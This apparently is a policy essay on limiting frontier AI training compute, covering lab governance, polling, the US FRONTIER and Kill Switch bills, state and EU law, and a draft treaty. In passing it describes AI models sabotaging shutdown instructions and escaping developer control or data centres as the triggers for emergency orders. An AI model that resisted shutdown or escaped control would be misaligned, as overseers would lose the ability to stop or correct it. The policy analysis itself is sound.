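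OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. It dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the structure it adopted that October, the nonprofit owned about 26% of the business and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general also secured a commitment that on safety and security questions the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The attorneys general are elected lawyers with no special knowledge of neural networks, but they probably did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than anyone inside the company. The nonprofit still has its own financial interest, since its wealth depends largely on the value of the business.

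### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to avoid some of these problems. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special share that lets them elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust only nominates the fourth director, and that a committee the founders are expected to control must consent to the appointment. The trust could then fill only three seats by itself, the same number as the other shareholders.

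The trust also can't dismiss Amodei directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it elects and removes directors, who would have to dismiss him.

On most other shareholder questions, the founders control 50.1% of the votes through one jointly held share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can outvote all the other shareholders. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the employees, many of whom own shares, could again be decisive in a dispute over safety. The trust will gain power as founders leave, but thezvi thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no particular strength in AI safety.

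Public investors have little influence. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that they must simply trust the founders to do the right thing. This would partly help a slowdown, because investors who wanted faster growth could not vote the founders out, but it does not make the founders accountable to anyone else.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, that is about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Someone harmed by a model would have to buy that many shares or sue on other grounds.

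On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is reassuring if the pressure is to release a model early, but democratic control is also political pressure, and a company that never bent to it would be unaccountable in the same sense criticized in the 2023 letter.

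Courts provide some outside accountability. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But damages usually come after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. American regulators commonly value a life at around $10 million or more when they compare the costs and benefits of a rule. At $10 million per death, Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, could compensate for at most 150,000 deaths. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no more financial reason to avoid a larger catastrophe than to avoid one of that size.

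### What the leaders now say

Altman and Brockman concede part of the argument. They wrote for OpenAI in November that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". Altman added that society will "soon" have to decide, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Neither proposed a vote, a public body or a date. In the meantime, they want developers to agree on common standards. If the companies choose the measure and the first threshold, they will have settled much of the question before society can decide it.

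In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes more bluntly that letting large technology companies regulate themselves is not "a complete solution" and that nobody should trust it to be one. He opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws, and says that obeying AI regulations should not protect companies from liability for harm they carelessly cause. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, which is some evidence that he means them.

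The companies' support for regulation also raises the suspicion that they want rules that favour them. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, made a similar point about OpenAI in 2023. She said in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* that its calls for regulation always came with a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that exempted everything it already sold. A threshold can be sensible even if it serves the company proposing it, and the companies know things that rule-makers need to hear. The better remedy is therefore to take their evidence in public and have someone other than the companies set the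 thresholds.

### What the public wants

Most Americans want slower progress, but the size of the majority varies with the question. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the results of an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

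Other pollsters have found larger majorities by offering only two choices. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks to rapid progress that keeps the country ahead of rivals such as China. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress is slower, rather than advance quickly despite potential mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). A question that pairs speed with mistakes makes caution very easy to choose, so the AP-NORC result is the better guide.

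Fox News also asked voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. The margin of error is three points, so the first three are nearly tied. Most voters (61%) chose some part of government, but they disagreed about which part.

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026 (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Respondents wanted companies and government to manage AI together and tended to doubt that companies would do so responsibly by themselves. They wanted slower development, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both goals can be met if China also slows down, or if the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Otherwise people would have to choose, and the published results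 don't show which goal they would give up.

Polls like these support the argument's first premise. They make it hard to claim that the public has quietly accepted the current pace, for instance by using the products. They also give politicians a reason to act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who now has one of the seven votes that control the founders' share, said of an early survey in 2023 that ordinary people seemed much more cautious about AI than the elite.

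But people can say that AI is moving too fast without supporting a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, or any limit on compute. Many may be worried about other dangers. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked for their main reason, 27% of that group mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, and only 17% mentioned the difficulty of controlling AI. A compute limit would do little for people who worry that today's chatbots are making their children lazy. These surveys also asked only Americans, though a catastrophe would affect people in other countries too.

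## Which public bodies could decide, and with what powers

No authority in the United States or the European Union can currently refuse permission for a training run because it is too large. Some can demand information about a model, and some can keep a finished model off the market. All of them would need new laws to limit training itself.

### What American law allows

Villasenor wrote in 2023 that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to impose a moratorium on training. Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and an agency that stretched an old statute to cover training would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance, and halting frontier AI would surely be such a question.

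Congress is in a stronger position, because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states. Villasenor noted that this power has limits, but the Supreme Court has mostly enforced them where the link to trade was weak. In 1995, for example, it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. A company that spends $500 million training a model to sell nationwide is plainly engaged in commerce.

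The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a more serious obstacle. Villasenor thought companies had a good but untested argument that they have a constitutional right to train large models on data they have lawfully collected. Some lower courts have treated computer code as speech, and in 2011 the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. But under a test the Court set out in 1968, the government may restrict conduct that is partly expressive if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more than necessary.

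A compute cap should do fairly well under that test, since it sets the same limit for every model, whatever the model is trained to output. The research restrictions in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would be more vulnerable, particularly if officials reviewed papers before publication. Villasenor expected companies to sue immediately over any moratorium, and he is probably right, but a limit passed by Congress could well survive the challenge.

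Officials have since found that one existing power, export controls, applies to frontier models. The sponsors of a House bill said in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had used these controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the models' hacking abilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so if a company trains a model in America and keeps it there, the department can control little beyond foreign employees' access.

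### What two presidents tried

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. They also had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's parameters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, but it gave officials no power to refuse a run.

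President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A reporting rule like Biden's would help to enforce a limit, since officials can't stop a training run they don't know about. But a limit has to last for years, so a rule that any new president can cancel immediately is a poor basis for one.

Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

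The companies that signed the US AI accord agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee oversee this work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is "morally binding" but adds no regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. An auditor who found a dangerous training run could tell the board, but only the company could stop the run.

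The accord may still lead to firmer measures. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and it is due to report by about the start of February 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

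The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to giving officials control over training. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for reinforcement learning and other later training. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of such a model if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack without human oversight or the model's escape from its developer's control.

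The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding about the risk. Stopping a company for a year would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. For the hypothetical run described earlier, which costs $25 million a day, the maximum fine would raise the cost by 40%, so executives might worry more about the other penalty, up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation.

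This power is for emergencies and applies to one company at a time. The secretary could not use it to hold the whole industry to twofold growth a year, because many of the runs affected would pose no imminent danger. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

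Trahan has proposed changes that partly meet this criticism. On 19 November she outlined a version in which officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). By 29 November she had not released the full text.

The original wording also leaves some doubt about whether an order could stop a model's first training run. The bill defines a frontier model as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that is available or in use in commerce. The hypothetical run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days would reach 10²⁶ after four days, but the company could argue that nobody was using the model yet. A court might reject this argument, since the bill lists "development" separately from use. Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly covering planned runs.

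Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but never lower it. This is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to turn the bill into a cap, because a cap would have to fall as methods improve.

### Other bills and the new Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, targets models already in operation. It would require developers to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their models. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction or its unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths. The bill would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A new model earns nothing while it is in training, so the bill would probably not cover it.

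Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were more likely to misuse a kill switch than to stop an emergency with it. He also feared "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law required. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier finds it dangerously unclear who would use such switches and when they would be justified. A power to stop training would need even clearer rules, because officials would be acting on a forecast of what a model might do.

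A 2025 Senate bill would have the Energy Department evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would ban their release unless the developer took part in the evaluation, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The developer could still finish training a model before it was evaluated. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold federal charters that they must renew every ten years. That would give the government great power over a company, but renewals would be too infrequent to control the pace of training.

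The superintelligence ban announced by Sanders and Casar would apply to development as well as release. According to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would cover systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Officials would have to predict before training whether a model would meet that description.

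Sanders has also called for a national moratorium on building data centres. Compliance would be easy to check because large building sites are hard to hide, and local governments can already refuse planning permission. But a moratorium would hold back inference as well as training, and companies could still use the chips they have. The largest companies already have more than enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

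None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still with a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped at the time for a November hearing and a possible December vote on a combined AI bill (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also reports that over half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. Trump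 has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", so a law limiting training would need substantial Republican support or for him to change his mind.

### What the states can do

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but none of these laws gives the state power to stop a training run. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risk. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes harm from a model's development, so the framework should cover dangers during training.

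A company must follow the framework it publishes. If it promised to pause under certain conditions and carried on anyway, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for each violation of up to $1 million, the cost of one hour of the hypothetical run.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, but an auditor can only check whether a company follows its safeguards. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, so developers could train models without it.

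A state that tried to cap training within its borders would mostly drive the work to other states. Banning the sale of models trained above the cap might work better. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of that pork comes from other states. A similar rule for AI would threaten companies with the loss of a large market. Companies could still use models trained above the cap in their own research, and they would challenge the rule in court.

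Congress could also take such powers away from the states. An early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation would have blocked state laws on how companies build models, for a period of three years. At a December debate, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws (2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

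The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would instead let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would have to judge which state laws are more protective, which is easy if a state sets a lower compute threshold than Congress but hard if its audits cover different risks.

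Amodei wants a federal law of this kind. He argues that, given the urgency, it should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. States could then respond if Congress sets a weak standard or fails to update it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said in the December debate that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and may lead some services to withdraw from a state.

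Amodei's argument is strong for audits and incident reports, because a company can usually satisfy a stricter state by doing more of the same work. It is weaker for a compute cap. A company trains a frontier model once for the whole country, so to sell it in every state, the company would have to obey the lowest state cap. California could in effect set the limit for people in Texas who had no vote on it. A cap should therefore come from Congress, even if states may add to the other rules.

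### The European Union

The EU has binding rules and a regulator that can enforce them. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", although the developer may try to show that it doesn't. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The second condition matters because large runs cross the threshold quickly. The hypothetical run would cross it in about ten hours, but its developer would have known months earlier, when it reserved the chips.

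Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce any serious risk it finds. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, roughly Anthropic's recent yearly rate, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion.

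These powers don't amount to a veto over training. The Act generally excludes research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and developers who notify the Commission don't need its permission to train. A developer could also train a model in America and use it to build the next one without offering it to European customers. To limit training, the EU would have to amend the Act to require advance approval, and could then ban the sale in the EU of models trained without that approval.

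The European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold as technology develops, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. American officials would lack this useful power under the FRONTIER Act. The threshold now triggers safety duties, but lawmakers could use the same procedure to adjust a cap.

### An international authority

No international body can limit training today. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council to govern the agreement and a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, though other countries with significant power over AI development might join later. Scher and colleagues keep it small so that the treaty can be changed quickly.

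They want the restrictions to apply worldwide. They estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, and that a pause by the two powers without global enforcement would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up. Members would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, the members could impose export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

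That last power is the most dangerous in the proposal because disruption could mean sabotage or military force, and the Council might act on mistaken intelligence. Most countries would have no seat on the Council, though they could be affected if it mistakenly acted or mistakenly held back. If both founding members had to agree, each could block action against itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar weakness. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a response.

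A compute treaty would need a much longer notice period for withdrawal than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a country can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but a country with a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP within a month of leaving a compute treaty. Inspectors would need to stay until the notice period ended, and the other members would need a plan for what to do next. The United States could normally join a compute treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting approved.

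In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. This would be closer to reviewing individual projects than to capping computing power worldwide. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, has reportedly been preparing an AI initiative for the group. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it would be a good place to start negotiations, but it has no inspectors and can't bind its members.

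### Capture and abuse of power

Any regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. OpenAI and Anthropic helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to remarks by the journalist Rebecca Kern in Broadband Breakfast. She added that this would reduce the industry's resistance to a federal law modelled on them. None of these laws lets officials stop a training run. Legislators may not have wanted that power, so its absence doesn't prove that the companies kept it out. But it is a reason to be careful about treating the companies' support as evidence that a law is strong enough.

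The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against capture. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Applicants for a licence would have to show they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, would report each year on the verifiers' independence.

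Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that each developer would still hire its own verifier, so the verifier would have the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators companies now choose. The threat of losing its licence would discourage leniency, but only after something had gone wrong. The agency could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning the verifiers itself and paying them from a fee on developers.

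A regulator that companies can't influence could still serve the politicians above it. Lau and colleagues report that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board in November 2026 to reinstate its chief executive. The federal government has also been taking ownership stakes in technology companies, according to Reason. A government that favours some companies, or owns shares in them, should not be able to stop their rivals' training runs at will.

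In his June essay, Amodei proposed limiting the government's powers to addressing four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His proposal concerned the release of models, but officials with power over training would need the same restraints, because halting a training run could damage a company even more than delaying a product.

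The FRONTIER Act would put some of these restraints into law. The secretary would have to give reasons for every emergency order, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. Nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the president could still act on other grounds, and could pressure the secretary, whom he can dismiss. The secretary would appoint the new official in charge of AI security without Senate confirmation. Requiring confirmation and a fixed term would give that official somewhat more independence.

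A company could ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days and prove that the evidence was adequate. After a final order, the company's last protection would be the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would normally stay in force while the court considered the case. Until there was a final order, the company could sue only on constitutional grounds. This restriction is reasonable if AI agents are escaping from a data centre, but harsh if an official has misread a forecast.

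An international body would be harder to restrain because it would answer to no common electorate or court. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian control, though they think this risk is smaller than the one the world already faces. Monitoring chips would threaten civil liberties much less than monitoring researchers would. Governments could therefore agree to limit compute first and leave any research restrictions to a separate agreement that their own courts could review.

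### Who should do what

No single public body should have all the powers needed to limit training compute. If one agency set the cap, reviewed training runs and heard appeals, a company could influence every decision by capturing that agency, and a company treated unfairly would have no independent body to appeal to. The table shows one way to divide these powers, using existing institutions where possible.

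| Task | Within the United States | Between countries | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Congress chooses the acceptable risk and the type of limit; a new AI agency adjusts the number up or down | Member governments, through a council | Companies give their evidence in public |
| Reviewing a run | Agency staff, helped by licensed verifiers whom the agency assigns | Each country reviews its own companies' runs | Developers pay a fee but cannot choose the reviewer |
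| Inspecting | A separate inspection office in the Commerce Department | A technical body with inspectors from rival countries | Inspectors see only what they need to check the limit |
| Enforcing | The commerce secretary orders a halt; the attorney general seeks penalties | Member governments, first through trade restrictions and sanctions | Emergency orders expire unless officials justify them again |
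| Hearing appeals | The federal courts, with a decision within weeks | An arbitration panel independent of the council | Judges see the secret evidence as well as the public reasons |
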